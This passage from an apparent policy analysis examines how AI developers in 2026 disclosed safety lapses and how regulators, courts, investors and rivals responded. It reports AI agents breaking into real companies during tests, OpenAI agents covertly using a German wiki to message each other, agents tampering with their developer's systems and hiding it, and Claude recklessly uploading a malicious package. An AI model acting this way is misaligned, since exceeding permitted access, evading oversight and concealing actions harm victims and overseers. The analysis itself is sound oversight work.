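The hacking incidents of July 2026 fit the chapter's category of serious cybersecurity breaches much better than the US definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI recognised its role in the Hugging Face breach on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on July 25. Anthropic identified its three incidents by July 24, so its deadline would have been about July 29, the day before it published.

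It is less clear that the Act required either report. Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and that the reporting duty relates to market access. The exemption could cover the unreleased OpenAI prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. However, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in Europe, also took part.

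The Code's wording is broader, because signatories promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. If Küsters is right, a signatory that failed to report such an incident might break the Code without breaking the Act.

Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were talking to the Commission by July 31. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned web article, quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. Hugging Face had announced the breach on July 16, so the quotation, if accurate, can only mean that OpenAI told the Commission before its own role was public.

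### The first requests under the new powers

In late August the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. According to the testing and certification company Nemko, the questions included how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and what access they give outside evaluators.

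AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's incidents and described them as a preliminary step before a possible investigation. The Commission did not name the more than 30 recipients, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins that summer, so most recipients had made no such admission. Some recipients had also not signed the code, because the Commission's list of signatories is too short to include them all. Disclosures by a few developers seem to have brought scrutiny to many, which does little to disadvantage the candid ones.

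In a separate case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5 and called it a case of misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* later reported that the company had filed an incident report with the Commission.

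The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. The takeover happened in the spring, and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything in public. The date matters because OpenAI may have told the Commission soon after it found out, while staying silent in public, or only after the researchers had reported the takeover.

It is also unclear which deadline applied, if any. The chapter's deadlines depend on harm or a serious breach, and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. Signatories have to consider "near misses", the chapter's term for events that could have become serious incidents, in their risk assessments, but these have no reporting deadline of their own. A developer could therefore lose track of its agents for two months and have no clear deadline for telling the AI Office.

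Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. The Commission had not announced any enforcement step over the wiki when The Next Web published its article in September.

### Telling the regulator or telling everyone

Publishing an admission exposes a developer to state attorneys general, customers and reporters as well as the AI Office. A confidential report may give the AI Office more information, because it has to cover root causes and failed safeguards that a developer could leave out of a public post. A late test requires no incident report, and a developer that tells the AI Office about one privately runs little risk of a fine and avoids publishing evidence that California could use.

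The public learns very little from confidential reports. In the wiki case, the public learned from outside researchers what the agents had done, and the Commission added only that a report existed. OpenAI's report therefore didn't spare the company any publicity.

Other developers need the information too. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, even a rival's, can be grounds for a signatory to reassess its own framework or update a model report, but only if the signatory hears about it. The AI Office could pass on a warning without naming the company, and signatories have agreed to consider such information when they identify risks. A public post reaches developers without the AI Office having to act, as OpenAI's reached Anthropic in July.

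## Admissions in investigations, lawsuits and share offerings

The state officials who acted against OpenAI after the July break-ins mostly used consumer protection and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business. These laws have no safe harbour, a rule that spares a party some penalties if it meets conditions such as prompt reporting. An admission that a developer writes for researchers or reporters may therefore later be quoted in a lawsuit.

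### What the states demanded from OpenAI

On August 3, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Alabama then issued a subpoena, and California opened an investigation and filed a lawsuit.

| | Letter from 15 states | Alabama | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 3 | August 24 | Subpoena September 30, lawsuit November 16 |
| Main demands | Preserve documents, protect whistleblowers, stop the hacking tests | Hand over all potentially relevant documents and data | Change how OpenAI develops and tests models, pay penalties |
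| Legal basis | Consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, none named | Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |
| Main evidence cited | Press reports and Hugging Face's timeline | The same account as the letter | OpenAI's statements to the state and the public, among other evidence |

The letter was not a court order, but the attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face sanctions in a later lawsuit if it failed to preserve the documents. They listed 11 categories, including every internal review of the break-in and every earlier case in which an OpenAI model had entered a system without permission.

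The attorneys general drew most of their case against OpenAI from sources outside the company. They took the details of the attack from Hugging Face, and the claims about missed warnings from a Reuters report that cited people familiar with OpenAI's practices. One of those claims was that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They used OpenAI's own post mainly for its wording, which they quoted in their list of documents and in their description of the tests they wanted stopped. Once someone had traced the attack to OpenAI, they could probably have made much the same accusations without the post.

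The Alabama Attorney General (2026), who had signed the letter, called the incident an "AI lab leak" when he announced his subpoena. A subpoena is legally binding, unlike the letter.

California has gone furthest. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco two months after announcing an investigation, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and argues that the company's testing is a public nuisance, roughly an activity that unreasonably endangers or disturbs the community.

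Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the penalty is up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Counting misleading statements could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer laws, based on roughly 240,000 violations in its marketing of pelvic mesh.

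California relies much more on OpenAI's own words than the 15 states did. The California Attorney General's complaint published a figure of over 80 losses of control, which he took from what OpenAI had told his office. Telling an official in confidence therefore protected OpenAI from publicity only briefly. The confidential report in the break-even example did the developer little harm partly because it stayed confidential, and a developer already under investigation can't count on that.

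Barmann reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. On the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively, but the state said the company had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had published an account of the break-in, but the state still wanted the underlying records.

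### Whether Anthropic and Meta were treated the same way

Pusateri's complaint can be partly tested because Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins. If admitting a break-in were enough to prompt a state lawsuit, all three companies should have faced one. Mills reports that neither Anthropic nor Meta had faced a state nuisance claim by mid-November.

When the 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3, Anthropic's disclosure had been in the news for at least three days (e.g. Zimmermann 2026, *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*), but their letter concerned only OpenAI's conduct. Meta's disclosure had reached the press by August 6, when *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon 2026) reported that the company blamed a mistake by its testing partner. Alabama's later subpoena still concerned only OpenAI.

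Federal officials treated Anthropic more like OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, demanded documents from both companies over recent safety incidents, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also names only those two companies. Days before the news broke, Anthropic had disclosed more incidents, including a false tip Claude sent Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. The FTC may have prepared its demands before that disclosure, so the timing does not show that the disclosure prompted them.

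The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence here that companies are penalized for disclosing safety lapses, because both had published their incidents. But Meta had also published its incidents, and the reports do not mention a subpoena to Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also make the most widely used or most capable models, which could have drawn the FTC's attention even without the disclosures.

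The states may have concentrated on OpenAI because its attack was more severe. California said that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Claude's break-ins were much simpler. Another possible reason is that Hugging Face had published a timeline the attorneys general could quote, while Anthropic's unnamed victims had not.

Late detection is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic took much longer to recognise its earliest break-in. It may have mattered more that Anthropic found its incidents itself.

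States were already investigating OpenAI before the break-in, so their focus on the company in August was not new. On June 12, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, covering advertising, health data and ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The same coalition had sent a warning letter to five companies in December 2025, including Anthropic and Meta, and OpenAI was the first of them to receive a subpoena.

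Another reason officials gave was that OpenAI had disclosed too little. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird complained that the company had "downplayed the severity of this breach" and been vague in public. Prosecutors who allege deception have an interest in saying this, but the complaint is consistent with the gentler treatment of Anthropic, whose first post included more of the awkward facts. Georgia officials also reacted mildly when they learned that Claude had accessed voter data, telling reporters there was no foul play, according to Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026).

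The comparison shows that an admission alone was not enough to lead to a state lawsuit. It doesn't show whether an admission makes an investigation more likely. None of this shows how officials would have treated a developer that kept the same break-in quiet, because nobody outside the company would know about it.

### What a court can do with an incident report

Courts usually exclude a statement made outside court if someone offers it to prove that its contents are true, but a company's opponent can use the company's own statements against it in this way. The statement doesn't have to be a confession, and the company can still argue that it was mistaken or incomplete. The company generally can't use its own post as proof, so its opponent can use the damaging parts more easily than the company can use the reassuring parts.

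An admission that helps a company explain itself to one audience can also help someone else sue it. In the AI Safety Index survey, OpenAI counted its withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in its favour. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o exploited a man's deteriorating mental state to keep him using it, and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

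A different rule protects the withdrawal itself. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove the defendant was at fault, because companies might otherwise delay repairs for fear of looking guilty. The plaintiff can sometimes use a repair for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

California's case could test that limit. The state mentions in its complaint that on September 25 OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, and that it ended the pause on October 1. The state generally couldn't use the pause to prove that the earlier testing was careless, but it might be able to use the end of the pause to argue that the danger continues and that the court should issue an order.

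The rule covers repairs better than explanations of what went wrong. Many US courts treat an investigation into the cause of an accident as separate from the repair that follows, so they allow it as evidence. This is awkward for developers, because outside experts most wanted to know the causes after the Hugging Face breach.

Legal privilege protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. A related rule gives some protection to documents prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. A company that publishes a document gives up that document's confidentiality, and may also have to release related material if it has published only the helpful parts.

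Hiring a lawyer to commission an ordinary technical review may not make the review privileged. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Anthropic's agreement with METR would be even harder to keep privileged if METR publishes its conclusions.

Suppose a developer publishes a report on a test in which its model reached the internet through an open connection. The report's contents would usually be treated as follows.

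| Content | Can an opponent use it to prove fault? |
|---|---|
| "We left the connection open for three months." | Yes |
| "Checking the connection beforehand would have prevented this." | Probably, though the company could argue that it is part of the repair |
| "We now check every connection before a test." | Generally no |
| "No customer data was exposed." | Yes, if it was false and misled customers |
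| An unpublished memo from the company's lawyer about its liability | Generally no |
| The test logs that the lawyer read | Yes |

These rules govern evidence in court, so they do not stop an attorney general from reading about a repair and asking what was wrong before it. Investigators can subpoena the logs even if the developer publishes nothing. Once an investigation has begun, an admission saves them time but may add little new evidence. An admission harms the developer more when nobody else knew there was anything to investigate, as with a late test or a training error.

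### Selling shares

A company that sells shares to the public has a stronger reason to disclose serious lapses. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, it must file a registration statement that describes its business and risks. Investors can sue if the document misstates a material fact, or omits one that the law requires or that readers need to avoid being misled. The company can be liable even if the omission was an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, so they also have reason to ask about lapses.

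A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A harmless test that ran three days late is almost certainly not material. Repeated losses of control could be, especially once a state has asked a court to change how the company develops its product. A training error is harder to classify because it depends on whether the company's safety case or sales rely on the part of training that went wrong.

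Staying silent about a lapse can cost a listed company money, as it did Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2018, Google found a flaw that had exposed private data from its Google+ social network. Internal advisers warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over the reports, and Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million in 2024.

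The investors had to identify misleading statements because a listed company has no general duty to announce every material problem immediately. The US Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud. The rules for a registration statement are stricter because they also cover required facts that the company leaves out.

In the break-even rule, this liability raises E, the cost of exposure. If investors' claims added 60 to the original example's E of 40, the break-even chance of exposure would fall from 25% to 10%. But an admission just before a listing may lower the share price. If that raised A, the cost of admitting, from 10 to 20, the break-even chance would rise to 20%. These figures are invented, and they apply only to lapses that matter to investors.

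OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to sell shares by mid-June, according to Harvey, and disclosed break-ins in July. Meta was already publicly traded. Securities law may therefore have encouraged all three disclosures, but Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's example explain the timing more directly.

OpenAI's June filing with the securities regulator was confidential, which means the public can't read it until the company is close to selling its shares. Harvey notes that a company must disclose an investigation as large as the 42-state one in its public filing, so OpenAI could not list without telling investors about it.

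Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, so its registration statement had to be public by then. Investors can check whether the statement's risk section describes unauthorised access by Claude as something that has already happened. If a company warns only that its models "could" break into other systems when it knows they already have, the warning may be misleading.

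## How rivals' silence changes the decision to disclose

How much an admission harms a developer depends partly on what its rivals do. If it is the only one to admit a break-in, it gets all the coverage. If three competitors have admitted the same thing, reporters write about the industry, and an attorney general could pursue any of several companies. A developer usually has to guess what its rivals will do, often without knowing whether they have had the same lapse.

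### Two developers with the same lapse

Suppose developers X and Y each find that one of their hacking tests ran with an open internet connection. Each must decide whether to publish without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented figures for the harm to each.

| | Y discloses | Y stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| X discloses | X pays 2, Y pays 2 | X pays 6, Y pays 1 |
| X stays silent | X pays 1, Y pays 6 | X pays 3, Y pays 3 |

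If only one developer discloses a lapse, it takes all the criticism, while its rival can read the disclosure and quietly fix its own tests with little harm to itself. If both disclose, they share the criticism. Mutual silence also has drawbacks, because neither developer learns from the other and the lapse could recur or leak.

Suppose two developers, X and Y, must each decide whether to disclose a safety lapse. X does better by staying silent whatever Y does. It loses 1 instead of 2 if Y discloses, and 3 instead of 6 if Y stays silent. The same is true for Y, so both stay silent and lose 3, although each would have lost only 2 if both had disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to disclose together wouldn't help unless somebody could enforce it, since each developer would lose 1 less by breaking it if the other kept it.

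This result depends on the silent developer losing little when its rival discloses. Suppose instead that once one developer publishes, reporters and researchers look for the same lapse at the other, which raises the silent developer's loss from 1 to 4. If Y discloses, X now loses 2 by disclosing too and 4 by staying silent, so it discloses. If Y stays silent, X still loses 6 by disclosing and 3 by staying silent, so it stays silent. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both disclose and one where neither does. Silence hurts a developer here because people investigate it, whereas in the unravelling argument silence hurts because people assume the worst.

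The outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If X thinks Y will disclose with probability *q*, X's expected loss is 2*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 − 4*q* from disclosing and 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + *q* from staying silent. X expects to lose less by disclosing only if *q* is above 60%.

It helps if one developer can disclose first and the other can see it. If X were certain that Y had the same lapse, it could publish, expect Y to follow, and lose 2 instead of 3. But if Y has no such lapse, X is alone in disclosing and loses 6. With these figures, going first is worthwhile only if X is more than 75% sure that Y has the lapse and will follow. In spring 2026, Anthropic admitted exposing its models' reasoning to graders and stood alone for a few weeks until OpenAI admitted the same kind of error.

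### The disclosures after July 21

In July 2026 OpenAI had little choice but to disclose before its rivals did, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach. Others soon described their own incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Who made it public | What happened | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Xbow, a security-testing company | Its agent had broken into a system seven months earlier | OpenAI's post, the previous day |
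| July 30 | Anthropic | Three break-ins | A search of its own records |
| August 4 | OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute | Models went beyond the limits of outside tests | Outside testers had found the incidents |
| August 5 | Meta | One break-in | The testing firm Irregular had told affected developers |
| August 26 | OpenAI | Agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems | The Hugging Face investigation |
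| September 4 | Four outside researchers | OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki | The researchers' own search |
| September 18 | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | Three break-ins | The Journal had approached Google |
| Late September | OpenAI, and the research group Transluce | Agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways | OpenAI's review and Transluce's own search |
| By October 10 | Anthropic | Claude had sent a false tip to police and submitted forms on a government website | Not known |

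The developer alone could not keep several of these incidents secret. OpenAI (2026) credited two outside testing partners with finding the incidents it described on August 4. The same day, the UK AI Security Institute said it had recorded 19 actions in July in which models tried to compromise real people and organisations. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

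OpenAI's late-August report was more voluntary. The company's own agents had tampered with its systems and in some cases tried to hide what they were doing. There was no outside victim to report the break-in, although staff could have leaked it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) noted that many of the report's details were new.

### One open connection, three developers

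Anthropic, Meta and Google come unusually close to meeting the model's assumption that the developers have the same lapse. All three had hired Irregular to run hacking tests, and in each case an AI model reached the internet through a connection that should have been closed. Irregular called Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026), and later confirmed that Google's incident involved the same security issues (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

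Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic published on July 30 and Meta on August 5. Google said nothing in public for about seven weeks.

Google's incidents happened in May. Its Gemini model was trying to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google didn't name the three companies. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google also didn't say which version of Gemini was involved.

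Google told the Journal it had not disclosed the incidents because it did not consider them examples of misalignment. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), summarising The Verge's coverage, reports that Google called the incidents "mistaken identity" and that Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately".

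Even if a developer's incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, that is a poor reason for silence. Anthropic thought the same of its own incidents and published them. The lapse was that people ran a hacking test with an open connection, however well the model behaved afterwards. If developers disclosed only misalignment, they would never have to disclose mistakes made by their own staff.

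Google has a better defence. It made sure the three victims knew, and it worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. By August 5, other developers had already learned about the open connection from Anthropic and Meta, so they would have learned less from a third announcement. This is also why the silent developer loses so little in the first version of the model, where another developer has already published the lesson.

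Meta's disclosure shows the advantage of disclosing after other companies have. The company said its model had exploited a flaw "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", which was true and also spread the blame. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) described the break-in as the third such case in recent weeks. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* treated the incidents as a problem for the industry. In the first week, the press did not present OpenAI's incident as one of several.

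Google's silence drew some criticism. TechSpot wrote in its headline that Google had kept the incidents "quiet for months", which is a little harsh if Google learned of them only in late July. But the delay kept Google out of the coverage in August, and by September a break-in during testing was no longer a new kind of story. When the Federal Trade Commission later demanded documents about safety incidents, the reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic. From outside, it is hard to see that seven weeks of silence hurt Google more than speaking up hurt Meta.

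That fits poorly with the second version of the model, in which a developer has more to lose by staying silent once another has disclosed. A reporter did find Google's incidents, so the chance of exposure rose, as the model assumes, but the penalty for being found out may have been too small to make silence the worse choice.

### xAI and the Chinese developers

In September, Sabin described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security breach of this kind. TechSpot's list of similar incidents covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Neither article describes one at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, but those companies may have published disclosures that these two American news stories don't mention, especially in Chinese.

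Alibaba, at least, had disclosed before the summer that one of its agents acted without permission, and the AI Safety Index gave it credit for this. The other developers' silence is hard to interpret. A developer that never used Irregular could not have had the lapse that Anthropic, Meta and Google shared, so its silence about Irregular would not show whether it is candid.

### Example, search or fear of discovery

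Xbow is the clearest case of a company following another's example. Its agents probe clients' systems for security holes, with permission. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the day after OpenAI's post, Xbow described an incident from seven months earlier. It had forgotten to turn on the guardrails for a laboratory test, and one of its agents hacked its way in and used stolen credentials to explore the target's Slack workspace. Xbow already knew about the incident, so it did not need to search for it. But it also sells automated hacking, so a story about an agent that is good at breaking in may be useful to it.

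Anthropic followed OpenAI's example by searching, and disclosed the break-ins it found. Irregular did not know about the open connection until Anthropic searched. It notified the other developers in late July, which is probably how Meta and Google learned of their own break-ins. If so, three of the summer's disclosures came from a single decision to search, and they are weaker evidence that developers are becoming more candid than their number suggests.

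Meta's motive is harder to judge. The Information reported, citing sources, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the victim's internal environment. It is unclear from Claims Journal's account whether Meta spoke before or after the sources did. Either way, Meta must have known that Irregular's staff knew and that reporters were asking about such tests. Google's motive is the easiest to judge, because it spoke when a newspaper already had the story.

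When one company admits a lapse, it shows other developers that they can survive an admission and gives reporters questions to ask them. It is therefore generally hard to tell whether developers who disclose next are following the example or fear discovery. The difference may not matter to a regulator that wants more disclosures, but it matters for lapses such as late tests, where no reporter knows what to ask and only the example could have any effect. No run of admissions about late tests followed Anthropic's in 2024.

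### Who gets searched

In the model, outsiders search the silent developer. In the autumn of 2026 they mostly searched OpenAI, which had already disclosed more than most.

In the German wiki case, for example, OpenAI was training agents on web research, and they used the wiki to leave each other answers. A human moderator noticed the spam on June 2 and began deleting it. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, and because the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". These details come from the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Nobody outside OpenAI connected the activity to the company until late August, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

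The agents' activity dropped to zero on June 22. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut them down, though the run could have just ended. If he is right, somebody at OpenAI may have known about the problem a month before the company's first post about Hugging Face.

More discoveries followed within days, and Reuters covered them in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026). Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. On the same day, Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the site of the Education Department's civil rights office. ABC News reported that Transluce also found crude hacking attempts on Library and Archives Canada from May 28 and June 9. Transluce did not confidently attribute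 those attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics were consistent with activity it had attributed to the company. The Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

The events of the autumn fit the warning from Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, that companies which volunteer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. But researchers might have had other reasons to concentrate on OpenAI. Its agents left traces on public websites, and it had the worst incident of the summer.

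OpenAI had also not disclosed the incidents that the researchers found, so in the model's terms it was the silent developer in those cases. Publishing one lapse invites people to look for others, which is a greater risk for a company with more than 80 losses of control, the number California later alleged, than for a company with only one. For a company with many lapses, a partial admission can be worse than either silence or a full account. Such a developer therefore has a reason to search all its records before it publishes anything, though the search would delay the warning to everybody else.

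Cooperation with outside testers has a similar effect, since a developer that gives them less access gives them fewer chances to find something embarrassing. The UK AI Security Institute could report 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because it had those models to test.

### What the first developer can gain

However, the first developer to disclose may get a gain, *L*, that its followers do not. A lone discloser then loses 6 − *L*, so it does better than under mutual silence if *L* is above 3. In the first version of the model, the rival would still stay silent, because it would lose 1 by staying silent and 2 by following. It would benefit from the other developer's disclosure without making its own. In the second version, the rival would follow.

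Influence over rules is the part of *L* with the best evidence, though that evidence comes from safety frameworks, not admissions. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, and describe the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. A company that moves first can end up with a law that resembles what it already does. A month after its own disclosure, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and it may have hoped for a similar result.

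There is less evidence on staff. Critics of Anthropic say its early promises made it a more acceptable employer to people who worry about AI. That would be a large benefit in a field where a few hundred researchers matter so much. But a promise to be careful attracts people for different reasons than an admission of carelessness does. No published data show that a developer gained customers by admitting a lapse.

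### A developer that blames competition openly

Developers rarely say that they are doing less for safety because of their rivals. Anthropic did in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was changing its rules rather than admitting a lapse, but it justified the change with nearly the same argument as the two-developer model.

The new policy has two lists. The first covers what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The second covers what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic says it will try to advance these measures but does not commit to carrying them out alone. The old policy had presented one of them, a security standard meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing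 a model, as Anthropic's own commitment.

Anthropic argued that the level of risk depends on every frontier developer. If it slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

A footnote in the old policy had already said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them, but under the revised policy it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In the second version of the model, two developers that each wait for the other will stay at the worse of the two stable outcomes. Anthropic partly offset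 this by promising a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards where the cost is comparable, which makes it less risky for another developer to go first.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the revision rather negatively, but came to see it more positively. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment to pause and follow it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the footnote when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that the added risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they preferred. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

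Critics accuse Anthropic of letting people believe the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund agree that it gave this impression and failed to correct it, and they report that some people now have less confidence in its new commitments. Harsher critics recalled senior employees telling sceptics that the policy plainly committed the company to pause, and said Anthropic had benefited from this for years. Some of them also thanked the company for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the policy just before a release, but they did not think an honest announcement excused a broken promise. Redwood Research had responded to the training errors in the same way, thanking the company for its openness without softening its criticism of the conduct.

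Williams and Freund raised a second worry, that when one company cites competition, others will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency in return. By the summer, the AI Safety Index had found weaker pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, though these companies may have had other reasons. Williams and Freund also argue that a company that believes only collective action will work should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

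Anthropic's revised policy commits it, whatever its rivals do, to publish a risk report every three to six months and to have a third party check each year whether it has followed its main procedures. Anthropic apparently thinks it can publish bad news alone but cannot pause alone. The risk reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, though, and the policy requires outside review of them only in narrow circumstances. The policy also replaced some firm promises with public goals that are explicitly not "hard commitments", so Anthropic can miss such a goal, and admit it, without breaking its own rules.

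### What developers tell each other privately

Developers could avoid some of the disadvantage of disclosing first by warning one another in confidence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by March 2025, when the forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

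These categories mainly describe dangers from attackers or from the models. An exploitable flaw in a testing setup could count as a vulnerability, so the open connection at Irregular arguably fits. A round of tests that finished late doesn't fit any of them, and a training error that exposed the chain of thought fits poorly. The Forum's public description doesn't mention a duty for members to tell each other about breaches of their own frameworks. A member that disclosed one would also give embarrassing information to the companies with the most to gain from it.

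The warnings known to have mattered in July came through other channels. Anthropic read OpenAI's public post, while Meta and Google heard from the testing firm Irregular. A testing firm has good reason to tell every affected client quickly, and it can do so without revealing whose test exposed the fault. But such a warning reaches only the firm's clients, so a developer that had made the same mistake in tests it ran itself would have needed a public account to learn of it.

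## How to write an admission and how to judge one

A public account can also mislead the developers it is meant to warn. Six weeks after Anthropic described its break-ins, it withdrew its explanation of their cause. A developer that decides to publish still has to choose what to include, and readers usually have to judge the admission without seeing the records behind it.

### When to speak

Admitting a lapse quickly matters most when outsiders can act on the news. People whose passwords were stolen can change them, and another developer can check its own tests. Nobody needs to act urgently on a test that ran three days late, so the developer can spend a few weeks finding out why. A weak admission leaves out when the company learned of the lapse, so readers can't tell whether any delay was justified.

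Anthropic published its first analysis six days after identifying its first three incidents. It wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated September 9, withdrew that claim. The company now thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It said it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

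In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic later showed the responses that the model had received from other systems, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

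Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its test environment in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It stopped trying to upload the package by the original route only when a line of text stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, so the company qualified its confident claim rather than reversing it.

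Anthropic could not have finished these experiments in July. But it could have avoided the mistake without them by writing that Claude had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation and that the company didn't yet know whether to believe those statements. Including an untested explanation was a bigger problem than publishing quickly.

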